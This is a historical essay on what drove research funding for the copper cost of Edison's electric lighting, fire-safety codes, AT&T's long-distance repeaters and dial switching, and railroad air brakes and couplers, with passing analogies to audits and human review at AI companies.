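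The next improvement was the three-wire system. Edison connected two 110-volt generators in series, which gave 220 volts between the outer wires, and ran a third wire from the point between the generators. Each lamp sat between the middle wire and one of the outer wires, so it still received 110 volts. The middle wire carried only the difference between the currents drawn by the lamps on the two sides, so it carried none when they were equal.

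Doubling the voltage cut the copper in the two outer wires to a quarter of what two wires had needed before, or an eighth in each. A middle wire of the same size added another eighth, bringing the total to three-eighths, a saving of 62.5%. With a middle wire of half that cross-section, the saving was about 69%. Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Essay, Edison Machine Works, Henry Guimaraes, August 29th, 1884* gives a range of 63% to 69% and describes conductors as generally "a great part" of a central station's cost.

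Other inventors wanted the same saving. Edison's secretary, Samuel Insull, reported in *Letter from Samuel Insull to Edward Hibberd Johnson, April 1st, 1883* that Edison was confident he had nothing to fear from John Hopkinson, a British engineer seeking a patent for a similar design. Insull traced Edison's version to experiments at Menlo Park, the laboratory that the investors had been funding. ETHW's *AC vs. DC* instead credits Frank Sprague, one of Edison's engineers, with refining an English idea.

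The three-wire system made it cheaper to supply places where customers lived further apart. Sunbury, a small Pennsylvania coal town, got the first one on overhead wires in July 1883. But the system's range was still limited. ETHW reports that it expanded the area a station could serve from one square mile to three. This is close to the expected increase, since the same copper per lamp now reached about 1.6 times as far and so covered about 2.7 times the area. Millard puts the new limit higher, at about six miles, but agrees that utilities still needed to go further to make a profit. People uptown from Pearl Street wanted electric light but could not get it. Copper then doubled in price, from 10 cents a pound in 1886 to 20 cents in 1888, because a French syndicate had cornered the market.

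### The switch to alternating current

A station running at 1,000 volts or more would have needed far less copper, but customers' lamps could not use that voltage, and there was no cheap way to reduce it with direct current. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, made the voltage easy to reduce with a transformer. In a transformer, the changing current in one coil of wire induces a current in a second coil, which a steady current cannot do. If the second coil has a tenth as many turns as the first, it delivers about a tenth of the voltage.

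Lucien Gaulard, a French inventor, and John Gibbs, his English business partner, demonstrated transformers in Europe in the early 1880s. They connected the transformers one after another along a line, so a change in the load on one affected the voltage at the others. George Westinghouse, an American manufacturer who had made his money in railway equipment, bought rights to their patents and paid the inventor William Stanley to develop a commercial version. Stanley connected the transformers side by side, so that each received the full voltage of the line. In 1886, he lit part of Great Barrington, Massachusetts, and Westinghouse opened a commercial system in Buffalo. Westinghouse stood to gain the customers Edison's stations could not reach. He also cut prices to win towns and large companies that could have bought from Edison.

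In *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Edward Hibberd Johnson, November 1886*, Edison calculated that an alternating-current machine could not be more than 70% efficient. Millard quotes him telling the financier Henry Villard that alternating current was "not worth the attention of practical men". Edison underestimated how much engineers would improve the technology, and he had more to lose than Westinghouse did.

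Feeders and the third wire had left most of Edison's system unchanged. Alternating current could power his lamps, but it required different generators, motors and meters. His meters measured how much metal a steady current moved from one plate to another, and alternating current moves the metal back when it reverses. In Hughes's terms, the third wire was a conservative invention and alternating current a radical one. Edison's companies owned patents, factories and stations for direct current that would lose value if customers switched.

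Alternating current replaced direct current more slowly than the usual story of Edison's defeat suggests. Using figures from British, German and American trade journals, Millard found that alternating current had only a small share of commercial supply until the late 1890s. Direct-current motors started better under a heavy load and their speed was easier to control, so tramways and lifts kept using them. Even at Niagara Falls, a major success for alternating current, the largest customers converted the power back to direct current. Engineers also kept the old direct-current networks in cities and supplied them from distant alternating-current stations.

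The people who paid to solve the copper problem did not reliably profit from it. Physics World reports that the contest left Westinghouse's company close to bankruptcy. Edison's company merged with a competitor in 1892 to form General Electric, which soon made alternating-current equipment, and Edison left the business. Investors had put money into both systems because they expected to profit, and that expectation was enough to get the research funded.

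### Fire insurers write the rules

The power lost in a wire becomes heat, so a wire that is too thin for its current can start a fire as well as waste power. In a May 1881 letter quoted in O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". According to a document from the same year, quoted by the software vendor Formlink Systems, 65 installations of electric lighting in New England mills were followed by 23 fires within six months. The count does not distinguish Edison's equipment from other makers', so it does not directly refute his claim, but it gave insurers of textile mills reason to worry.

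That October the New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopted rules for electric lighting. Its *Text of 1881 "Code"* required wires to have 50% more conductivity than their lamps needed, two coats of approved insulation, and minimum distances between wires. A copper wire with 50% more conductivity contains 50% more copper, so the rules required more copper inside customers' buildings when Edison was trying to use less.

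Insurers could enforce such rules because property owners wanted fire insurance. By December 1882 the Edison company was telling a sceptical newspaper reader that the underwriters' inspector had filed certificates permitting the use of its light. Insurers elsewhere copied or adapted the New York rules, and by 1895 the United States had five conflicting codes. In March 1896, 23 people met in New York to produce a single code. They included representatives of insurers, architects, telegraph companies, General Electric and Westinghouse, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. The National Board of Fire Underwriters issued the resulting National Electrical Code in 1897. Manufacturers had their own reason to help, since making one switch for the whole country is easier than making five versions.

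In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories to find out which products were safe. Insurance associations funded it at first, and manufacturers later paid fees to have their products tested. Sharing the cost made sense for the insurers, because an insurer that tested a switch alone would have given its competitors useful information for free. The laboratory's people also helped write the rules. Dana Pierce chaired the committee behind the 1920 edition of the code and became the laboratory's president three years later (NEMA, *The 1920 National Electrical Code*, 2019).

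Testing affected what people bought. An 1899 supplement to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* listed approved fittings and advised electricians to use no others. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured factories, advised owners to require approved fittings in every contract for electrical work. A manufacturer of dangerous switches risked losing sales, even to buyers who knew nothing about electricity. Insurers had created some of the demand for safety without a law, whereas governments later had to create that demand for scrubbers. Advocates of audits for AI developers hope for an effect similar to the insurers'.

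Edison invested in safety where an accident might scare off household customers. Millard writes that Edison feared one serious accident would ruin electric light in the home. He kept the voltage low, put his wires underground and introduced a fuse, a wire that melts and breaks the circuit when the current becomes too strong. Even so, a leaking junction box near Pearl Street once electrified the damp soil under a road, and a crowd gathered to watch passing horses rear up from the shocks.

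### Electric shocks and the campaign against alternating current

Other companies' street lighting was more dangerous. Their arc lamps, which produce light from a spark between two carbon rods, ran at high voltage on overhead wires with thin cotton insulation. People called the wire "underwriters" because insurers had approved it, and then "undertakers" because it killed so many people. The insurers' approval did little to protect linemen, whose electrocutions did not lead to fire insurance claims.

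One lineman died on a pole within sight of New York's City Hall, and a crowd watched his body burn. For days afterwards people dropped coins for his family into a box nailed to the pole. *Thomas Alva Edison* credits public anger over such accidents with speeding up the move to underground wires in many places and with the creation of New York's board of electrical control. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, first published its safety rules for electrical workers in August 1914, almost 33 years after the New York insurers adopted theirs. Some companies may have had their own rules earlier, so the gap only roughly indicates how much longer workers waited.

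Edison's side paid for experiments on electric shock for a commercial purpose. National Geographic's *Edison and Tesla* (2016) describes how its direct-current systems were losing market share to Westinghouse, and how it responded with sensational newspaper stories about the danger of alternating current. At Edison's laboratory in West Orange, New Jersey, engineers placed a stray dog on a metal sheet connected to an alternating-current generator and left the current on until the dog died. They did the same to larger dogs, calves and horses. The experiments influenced a commission seeking a more humane method of execution, and in 1890 New York used alternating current in the first electric chair. Nikola Tesla, whose motor patents Westinghouse had bought, replied by passing alternating current through his own body in front of an audience. He used a much higher frequency than power companies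 did, so the demonstration was poor evidence about the danger of their wires.

High-voltage alternating current could kill, and Edison had preferred low voltages before he had Westinghouse to compete with. But the animal experiments were of little help to anyone trying to make the system safer. Customers' lamps ran at low voltage under either system, so the danger depended mainly on how often people would touch the high-voltage lines and how often a faulty transformer would let that voltage into a house. Killing dogs gave Edison's salesmen an argument, but it didn't show how often either would happen, or improve insulation or transformers.

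The fear did affect regulation. Millard writes that strict rules on high voltage slowed alternating current in North America and stopped its spread in Britain. But British local councils were also defending their own small networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay there came from concern about safety.

### Why the two problems attracted different funders

The copper problem passes all four tests. It stopped growth, because beyond a certain distance each new customer cost more in wire than the company could recover. The companies and their customers bore the cost, and anyone who patented a solution could hope to sell it. Researchers also had a well-defined problem. Edison could calculate how much copper a third wire would save before he dug up a street, which must have made it easier to persuade investors.

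Electrical fires did not stop growth in the same way. By 1890, years before the code, Canada alone had an estimated 70 electric light companies. Fires raised costs, mostly for property owners and their insurers, and an installation became hard to sell only where an insurer or a city refused to accept it. Insurers gained from fewer fires and had enough money and organisation to pay for tests. Linemen and passers-by, who suffered many of the shocks, lacked the money and organisation to do the same.

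Difficulty does not explain the difference, because thicker wires, better insulation and fuses were easier to develop than a transformer, and engineers knew about all three by the early 1880s. There are no good figures for comparing total spending on copper and on safety, so it is unclear how much more research the copper problem attracted. But people who stood to lose money paid for much of the work on both problems. Protection for linemen came later because their deaths cost the companies and the fire insurers comparatively little.

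## The telephone: long-distance signals and manual switchboards

Telephone companies also spent heavily on copper, but no affordable thickness of wire could carry a conversation from New York to San Francisco. AT&T, which in 1899 became the parent of the Bell System of regional telephone companies, could sell long-distance calls only as far as customers could understand the words. It hired physicists and bought patents to extend that distance. It was much slower to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. An inventor outside the company devised an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919.

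### Why a voice fades along a wire

A telephone converts sound into a current that rises and falls many times a second. The wire's resistance turns part of the current's energy into heat. The line's two wires also store electric charge between them, and each rise and fall has to fill and empty that store. High-pitched sounds change the current faster than low ones and usually lose more strength, so a distant voice sounds muffled as well as faint.

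The losses compound with distance. If half the power survives a 100-mile line, a quarter survives 200 miles and about a thousandth survives 1,000. Thicker wire reduces the loss but costs more. *The Conquest of Distance by Wire Telephony* (Shaw, 1944) describes a 1910 study in which the AT&T engineer Frank Jewett judged a coast-to-coast line without amplifiers uneconomic. The line would have needed four wires, each weighing 774 pounds a mile, or about 10 million pounds of copper over the 3,359 miles of the eventual route.

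### Loading coils

Inductance, a circuit's opposition to changes in current, can reduce the loss. On a line with enough of it, the fraction of the signal's strength lost in each mile is approximately

(R/2) × √(C/L) + (G/2) × √(L/C)

where R is the resistance, C the capacity to store charge, L the inductance and G the leakage through the insulation, all per mile. The first term is the loss in the copper and the second is the loss through the insulation. Quadrupling the inductance halves the first and doubles the second, which is a good trade on a well-insulated line. As in electric lighting, the saving comes from carrying the same power at a higher voltage. Neither term depends on pitch, so speech arrives less muffled too.

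The English physicist Oliver Heaviside published the theory in the 1880s, but the British Post Office, which ran the country's telegraphs, did not apply it. *The Evolution of Inductive Loading for Bell System Telephone Facilities* (1951) recounts that in the United States, the Bell engineer John Stone Stone patented a two-metal wire with added inductance in 1897. To save money, the company began its experiments on an artificial line with small separate coils instead. Coils inserted at intervals in a real line worked if they were close enough together not to block the higher frequencies of speech. George Campbell, another Bell engineer, had determined the spacing by early 1899.

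Michael Pupin, a professor at Columbia University, reached a similar design at about the same time and won the patent dispute. AT&T bought the rights and had paid him $455,000 by 1917. In a 1909 memo that Shaw reprints, AT&T's chief engineer, John Carty, put the savings on construction in New York and New Jersey alone at more than $7 million. Carty was asking for more staff and had reason to exaggerate, but even a tenth of his figure would exceed what AT&T had paid Pupin by 1917.

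Coils roughly doubled the distance a voice could travel. By 1906 loaded lines of fairly thin wire, with a coil about every eight miles, reached some 1,000 miles. Thicker wire was harder to load. AT&T put coils on its New York–Chicago line in 1901 but removed them in 1905, because in wet weather the line sometimes performed worse than one without coils. Rain increased the leakage, and the coils magnified its effect, as the second term of the formula shows. After engineers improved the insulators, coils extended the range of thick wire about 2.3 times, and in May 1911 AT&T opened a line from New York to Denver. Carty had predicted that the company could not extend its lines any farther with coils alone.

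### Repeaters and the line to San Francisco

To go beyond Denver, AT&T needed a repeater, a device that amplifies the signal partway along the line. It had one from 1904, in which a telephone receiver shook the carbon button of a transmitter. At the midpoint of the New York–Chicago line, it improved speech as much as shortening the line by 300 miles would have. But its moving parts had inertia, so they could not respond equally well to all the sounds of a voice, and the repeater did not work on lines with loading coils.

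Jewett thought the answer was beams of electrons, which have almost no inertia. At his request, the physicist Robert Millikan recommended a doctoral student, Harold Arnold, who joined Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, in January 1911. In Hughes's terms, Jewett had turned a reverse salient, the fading of speech, into a critical problem that a physicist could work on.

Arnold first tried to build an amplifier from a mercury arc. In October 1912 the independent inventor Lee de Forest brought AT&T his audion, a glass tube in which a heated filament releases electrons and a positively charged plate attracts them. A small voltage on a wire grid between the two controls the much larger flow to the plate. The audion amplified faint speech well, but at telephone strength it distorted the sound and filled with a blue haze. Arnold saw it the next day and recognised that gas left in the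 tube was causing the haze and that a better vacuum would prevent it. Shaw reports "considerable chagrin" that the company's own researchers had not seen the possibilities earlier. AT&T bought the rights to use the audion in telephone repeaters for $50,000 in 1913, and later paid de Forest and other inventors for further rights.

Even with a good amplifier, a repeater could pick up its own output and howl, like a microphone near a loudspeaker, because current travels both ways on a telephone line. Campbell showed mathematically that two one-way amplifiers could avoid this if each end of the repeater had an artificial circuit that closely imitated the real line. The real lines were too irregular to imitate, partly because lightning had been magnetising the coils, so engineers redesigned the coils. Near the Great Salt Lake, workers cleaned salt off the insulators with steam from an old steam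 car's boiler.

The New York–San Francisco line opened to the public in January 1915. With six repeaters installed, the line and its equipment lost 60 decibels, so without amplification a millionth of the original power would have arrived. The repeaters restored 40 decibels, so about a hundredth arrived. Bad weather roughly doubled the loss on the line, and staff adjusted the repeaters by hand.

For a few days in January 1915, AT&T also ran the service on this line with improved mechanical repeaters, although the vacuum tube usually gets the credit for making the line possible. Shaw, who worked on the project, calls the results "fairly satisfactory". The tube's larger advantage came later. By 1920 engineers had removed the loading coils from the line and used twelve better repeaters instead. This cut the remaining loss from 20 to 11 decibels and doubled the range of frequencies the line carried.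 The coils, which had been the solution in 1900, had become an obstacle on open-wire lines but stayed useful in cables.

### Why AT&T built a laboratory

In January 1905 AT&T's engineering department in Boston had 195 employees, and much of their work was routine. In 1907 the company's new president, Theodore Vail, appointed Carty, who combined the Bell System's development laboratories at Western Electric in New York. A separate research branch followed in 1911, where physicists like Arnold worked on repeaters. Carty's organisation became Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925.

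The telephone business kept growing even though speech faded over long distances. The Bell System added about 800,000 telephones between the end of 1905 and the end of 1907, when nobody in New York could call California. But fading limited how far calls could reach, which mattered because Vail wanted a single service for the whole country. Businessmen planning San Francisco's 1915 world's fair also pressed him to connect the city in time. Vail built the transcontinental line even though, according to a 1921 biography that Shaw cites, some of AT&T's directors liked the idea but did not expect it to be profitable.

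Carty's memo also gives commercial reasons for the research. He worried about the independent companies, which had 3.1 million telephones at the end of 1907, compared with the Bell System's 3.0 million. Better long-distance service would put them at a disadvantage. Pupin's patent had nine years left, so each year of delay would waste part of AT&T's exclusive use of it. Carty also warned that people working on wireless telephony might invent a good repeater first, and that whoever controlled one would have great influence over wireless.

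AT&T therefore began the work while it faced strong competition, but its position became more secure as the work went on. A settlement with the government in 1913 effectively made it a regulated monopoly. Because it owned the long-distance lines, many local companies and the manufacturer, it kept most of the savings from a better repeater. A small telephone company would have had little use for a device that improved calls over 3,000 miles.

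AT&T also paid for reliability when failures embarrassed it. In March 1909, a blizzard brought down the wires around Washington during President Taft's inauguration and cut the capital off for several hours. Vail ordered an underground cable from Boston to Washington, which engineers completed in October 1913. Important customers had noticed the failure, so AT&T had reason to act without a law requiring it.

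### Negative feedback

In the 1920s, AT&T's main problem changed from distance to the number of calls it could send over the same wires. Carrier systems put several conversations on one pair of wires at different frequencies. An amplifier that slightly distorts one conversation creates new frequencies that can interfere with the others. Western Electric hired Harold Black in 1921, and *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More* (Guarnieri, 2017) describes his assignment as a three-channel system whose amplifiers distorted too much when connected in series. A long line might use 40 or 60 amplifiers, according to Electronic Design's *What's All This Negative Feedback Stuff, Anyhow?*, so even a little distortion in each could add up.

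In 1927 Black thought of subtracting a small part of an amplifier's output from its input. Suppose the amplifier multiplies a signal by 10,000, and the circuit feeds back a hundredth of the output. The overall gain is then

10,000 / (1 + 10,000/100) ≈ 99

If an ageing tube loses half its amplification, the gain falls only to about 98. The circuit also divides distortion produced inside the amplifier by 101, because it feeds any error back and largely cancels it. Black built in more gain than he needed so that he could "throw away the excess gain", a phrase quoted in *The Benefits of Negative Feedback*.

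Black worked for AT&T, so the company did not have to buy this invention from an outsider. Telephone calls already crossed the continent, so feedback extended the network mainly by letting more calls share a line without interfering with one another. It was one of several improvements that helped the transcontinental network grow from a single group of circuits to about 500 circuits on five routes by 1944.

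In *Opening Black's Box* (2000), the historian David Mindell cautions against a simple story in which the network needed clean amplifiers and Black supplied one. The familiar version relies heavily on Black's recollection, decades later, of a sudden idea on the ferry to work, and Mindell argues that it separates the invention from the network that gave it a purpose and from the colleagues who made sense of it. A feedback amplifier can oscillate, and Black had no general theory of when this would happen. Harry Nyquist published one in 1932, and Hendrik Bode developed methods for designing amplifiers that stayed stable.

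Mindell's criticism limits what the case can show about research in general. Distortion gave Black a reason to look for a better amplifier, but engineers had spent years trying to get more gain, and they couldn't tell from the need alone that the solution was to give most of it up. AT&T could pay people to work on the problem for years without knowing what they would find.

### Switchboards and their operators

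To make a local call in 1900, a customer usually told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator plugged a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic alternative in 1889 and patented it in 1891. According to a popular story, the local operator was a competitor's wife and had been sending Strowger's callers to her husband. Some independent companies bought Strowger's system, especially for small rural exchanges that could not easily afford a night operator.

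AT&T took far longer to convert to dial service. It introduced its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and completed its last conversion on Santa Catalina Island, California, in June 1978 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). About 32% of the Bell System used dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

Manual switching had worked well in small networks, but it got harder as the number of possible connections grew. For n telephones, that number is n(n − 1)/2, so a town with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible pairs, and a city with 45,000 has over a billion. In a large city, one operator took the caller's request and usually passed it to a second, who rang the destination. Sometimes a third had to connect the two exchanges. The first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times while also timing calls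 and writing bills. As networks grew, operators had more exchange names to learn and more switchboard positions to reach, and they made more mistakes.

Feigenbaum and Gross treat operating costs as rising with the square of the number of telephones. That probably overstates how fast the actual workload grew, because people do not call everyone they could. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the United States grew about tenfold, while the number of calls grew only about sixfold. But AT&T had trouble finding enough operators. The industry employed nearly 190,000 of them by 1930, and one observer that year expected it would soon need most of the eligible young women in American cities. AT&T made the shortage worse by hiring mainly young, white, American-born women.

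### Why automation took so long

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found neither significant savings nor better service. It kept testing, and in 1917 its engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70–80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the organisation of the company also slowed the change, because so many other activities depended on operators. Customers asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial with numbers alone, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let callers dial the start of the name. It also had to replace telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, find new ways to time calls, persuade sceptical managers, and get regulators to approve new prices. Machines and manual switchboards had to work together during the change, since no city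 could cut off calls to its neighbours.

The researchers looked for signs of this reorganisation by combining census records with newspaper reports of when cities switched to dial. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. This is good evidence that automation changed other jobs, but it doesn't show how many years of delay the reorganisation caused. AT&T's failed early tests suggest that poor machines account for much of the delay before 1917.

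City size explains much of the delay after that. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. Automatic switching saved the most where manual switching was most complicated, but many Americans lived in places where manual switching was still simple. AT&T's monopoly seems a less likely explanation, because the change also took 64 years in Britain and 79 in Australia, where state organisations ran the telephones.

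For decades, a person took part in almost every call without holding the Bell System back. Operators became a bottleneck in large cities when growth made their work too complicated and there were too few people to hire. AT&T responded mainly by taking operators out of ordinary local calls, though it kept them for long-distance, information and emergency calls. If human review ever limits an AI company's growth in the same way, the company may invest in reducing the need for review rather than in helping reviewers do it better.

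The change hurt the women already working as operators more than it hurt AT&T or its customers. Feigenbaum and Gross find in *Answering the Call of Automation* that a decade after their city switched to dial, these women were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. Young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew.

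## Railroads: air brakes and car couplers

American railroads ran passenger and freight trains over the same tracks and could buy the same safety equipment for both. They put air brakes on nearly all their passenger trains within about eight years of the brake's invention, but after twenty years fewer than 8% of freight cars had them. Couplers, which join one car to the next, followed much the same pattern. Inventors had patented thousands by the late 1880s, but most freight crews still worked with a type that crushed their hands.

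### How the air brake worked

In the 1860s, brakemen slowed a train by turning a handwheel on each car. On freight trains they did this from the roofs of moving cars, and some died when they fell or hit an overhead obstruction.

George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869. To stop the train, the engineer sent compressed air from a pump on the locomotive through a pipe to a cylinder on each car, which worked the brakes. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, points out that if the train broke in two, nobody could apply the air brakes.

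Westinghouse's automatic version applied the brakes when pressure in the pipe dropped. The pipe stayed under pressure while the train was running, and each car carried its own reservoir of compressed air and a "triple valve". When the engineer let air out of the pipe, the valve on each car released air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder. Air also escaped from the pipe if the train broke apart, so the brakes came on by themselves.

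Railroads had a commercial reason to buy air brakes for passenger trains. In December 1876, a bridge collapsed at Ashtabula, Ohio, and 86 people died. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993) describes how newspaper pictures of such wrecks frightened some Americans into refusing to travel by train. In 1877, Massachusetts's railroad commissioners declared the change to air brakes complete in their state. By 1889, 23,540 of the country's 25,665 passenger cars, or 92%, had automatic air brakes.

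Usselman cites a history of the safety movement which argues that people were worried about passengers before the air brake existed, but became concerned about freight trains and their crews because of it. If so, the invention helped turn a danger that people had accepted into one they thought railroads should remove.

### Why freight trains waited

Railroads owned more than 800,000 freight cars in 1885 and constantly exchanged them so goods could cross the country in the same car. An air brake needs an unbroken pipe from the locomotive, so one car without a pipe cut off every car behind it. A company that equipped its own cars therefore gained little when it ran them in trains full of other companies' cars. AT&T could decide by itself to put amplifiers on its long-distance lines, but a railroad that wanted air brakes on ordinary freight trains needed other railroads to buy them too.

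Usselman argues that most railroads equipped their freight trains with air brakes only after they had found ways to act together on technical matters. The exceptions support this argument. The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific adopted air brakes early. They had mountain routes, where good brakes were worth more, and common ownership made it easier for western companies to change at the same time. By 1891, 75–80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to historical notes published by Stanford University. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought them for cars that carried livestock, a valuable cargo.

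The brake also had a technical fault. Air drained only from the front of the pipe, which mattered little on a short passenger train. On a long freight train, however, the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which ran into them with a violent shock. Managers on three western lines wrote to the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad about these shocks.

The Master Car-Builders' Association, a society of managers who designed, bought and repaired railroad cars, set up a committee to test brakes for freight trains. Its trials on the Burlington line in 1886 and 1887 showed the fault clearly, and Westinghouse corrected it in 1887 by enlarging the pipe and altering the triple valve. In an emergency, a pressure wave now travelled the length of the train almost at once, and the valve on each car let air from the pipe straight into the brake cylinder. In Hughes's terms, the trials had turned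 a general complaint about freight brakes into a critical problem, which Westinghouse solved in only about a year.

It was less clear whether the brakes would pay for themselves. In letters from 1884, Burlington managers argued about the value of faster freight trains. Usselman accepts that, in hindsight, railroads may have been right to wait, because air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did. But he found that managers at the time did not fully understand the economic effects, so they don't deserve credit for working this out.

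The contrast between passenger and freight trains therefore arose partly because passengers, unlike brakemen, were customers, and partly because freight trains were longer and made up of many companies' cars.

### Thousands of coupler patents

The usual freight coupler was the link-and-pin. Each car had an iron socket at its end. As two cars came together, a brakeman stood between them, guided an iron loop from one socket into the other, and dropped a pin through to hold it. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* notes that mangled hands and missing fingers marked an experienced worker. The heavy buffers beside the coupler made the job worse because the gap between them was not standard. In an 1879 survey of five railroads, cited by the railroad history site ORHF, the space for the brakeman's body ranged from 12½ to 28 inches.

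Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia with no engineering training, patented a better coupler in 1873. It worked like two hands with their fingers hooked together, and it locked when the cars met, so nobody had to stand between them. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* recounts that the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars over the next four years, while the company's 5,000 freight cars kept their links and pins. Its parent, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted Janney's coupler for passenger cars in 1876 but left its 13,697 freight cars as they were, even though it had seen the coupler work.

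Janney had many competitors. Invention & Technology counts more than 900 coupler patents by 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887, yet less than a tenth of the nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers in 1888. Usselman reports a similar federal count of slightly over a million cars in 1889. The low share fits the historian Mark Aldrich's account in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that railroads began to deploy the new brakes and couplers after 1888.

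The patent totals come only from the magazine, but they are plausible. They imply about 260 new coupler patents a year between 1875 and 1887. Usselman (1999) found in *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and the Pipelines of Innovation* that the Patent Office was already granting more than 500 railroad patents a year in 1865.

Inventors kept offering devices to railroads even though railroads were difficult customers. The companies had skilled mechanics and their own workshops, so they preferred to buy a licence and make a device themselves. Some used patented devices without paying, expecting a court to charge them at most three times a low licence fee. In the 1870s, federal courts in Illinois imposed a harsher penalty in a case about a brake linkage that let a brakeman set two brakes at once. The courts based damages on what the device had saved the railroad, which came to $455 per car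 per year of use in the first judgment. The Supreme Court overturned the rulings in 1878 because railroads had tried similar linkages before the patent.

Usselman notes that even a careful account of savings would have missed benefits that are hard to price, such as safety and comfort. An inventor could show a judge how much a brake had saved in wages, but the company's accounts had no comparable figure for a coupler that kept workers from losing fingers.

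### Cheap injuries and other people's cars

Railroads paid little when a worker's hand was crushed. Aldrich explains that courts usually rejected an injured worker's claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the worker was partly at fault. Surveys from around 1900 found that families received compensation for only about half of fatal accidents in American workplaces, and that the average payment was about half a year's pay.

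Aldrich estimates that a worker's death before 1908 cost a railroad perhaps $200. At that rate, the deaths of the 310 trainmen killed coupling cars in 1893 cost the whole industry about $62,000. Even if each of that year's 8,753 coupling injuries had cost as much as a death, which is surely too high, deaths and injuries together would have cost about $1.8 million. Lobbyists put the cost of equipping the country's freight cars with couplers and air brakes at $25–30 million. They had reason to exaggerate, and the equipment would last for years, but a railroad considering only its accident costs would not have hurried to install it.

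Railroads exchanged cars, which made the investment even less attractive. If a tenth of all freight cars have automatic couplers and the cars mix at random, both cars will have one in only 1 of every 100 couplings (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). This rises to 25 in 100 when half the cars have them, and 81 in 100 when nine-tenths do. The first company to pay gets very little for its money, so each has a reason to let the others go first. Real cars did not mix at random, and a railroad that kept its cars mostly on its own lines had more to gain, partly because they coupled more often with each other.

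Car superintendents had so many couplers to compare that they tended to put the matter aside, which made agreement harder. The Master Car-Builders' Association postponed the question year after year until 1885, when it began serious study. It tested the better designs and chose the Janney type as its standard in 1887. In 1888 McConway and Torley, the Pittsburgh firm that made Janney's coupler, waived part of the patent so that other manufacturers could make compatible couplers.

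This removed two obstacles, since railroads now had a common design and did not have to buy from a single supplier. But the standard was only a recommendation, and few railroads followed it quickly. Each company still had to pay to equip its own cars, while much of the benefit went to brakemen on every line the cars visited.

### Coffin's campaign and the Safety Appliance Act

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher, took up the cause after he saw a brakeman's hand crushed between two cars. He wrote newspaper articles about injured trainmen and spoke to churches, unions and the car builders themselves. In 1883 he joined Iowa's railroad commission, and he eventually got a state safety law passed. Several other states had also passed coupler laws, but their requirements conflicted, a serious problem for cars that crossed state lines. Coffin went to Washington to lobby for a national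 law.

Invention & Technology gives Coffin most of the credit and calls the railroad unions surprisingly passive, but McDonald, writing for the Federal Railroad Administration, says the unions strongly supported safety laws. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads, also helped by publishing its first accident statistics in 1889–90. Legislators had previously relied on incomplete figures and stories like Coffin's, but now they could see how many trainmen were dying.

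Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. From January 1898, cars in interstate traffic had to have couplers that joined automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Trains needed enough air-braked cars for the engineer to control their speed without brakemen. The fine was $100 for each violation. The Act also stopped railroads from arguing that a worker injured by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in his job.

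Railroads missed the deadline. Only 68% of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898, and many companies said that the depression of the mid-1890s had prevented them from buying brakes. The government postponed the deadline to January 1900 and then to August 1900. Congress strengthened the law in 1903 by requiring at least half the cars in a train to have power brakes, and the ICC raised this minimum to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

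The law left some questions about standards open, and the Supreme Court decided one of them in 1904 in *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co.* Supervisors in Utah had ordered a brakeman to join a locomotive with a Janney coupler to a dining car with a Miller hook, an older design. The two would not lock together on impact, so the brakeman went between the locomotive and the car and lost his hand. The Court held that automatic couplers do not satisfy the Act if they cannot couple automatically with each other, according to the summary on the legal website Justia.

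### Fewer coupling accidents

McDonald's figures show about 49 coupling injuries for every 1,000 trainmen in 1893, 28 in 1899 and 11 in 1901. The rate fell by more than half in the last two years, as the final deadline passed, which is good evidence that the law worked. The earlier decline is harder to interpret because the rate had already fallen to 35 by 1894, years before railroads had to comply, and the depression probably helped by reducing traffic. The rate was still 11 in 1908, so railroads kept most of the gain as business recovered.

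The table gives Aldrich's figures for deaths per 1,000 American trainmen, which show how their other risks changed. The row for other causes is the total minus the two rows above it.

| Cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Falling from cars or hitting overhead obstructions | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| Total | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

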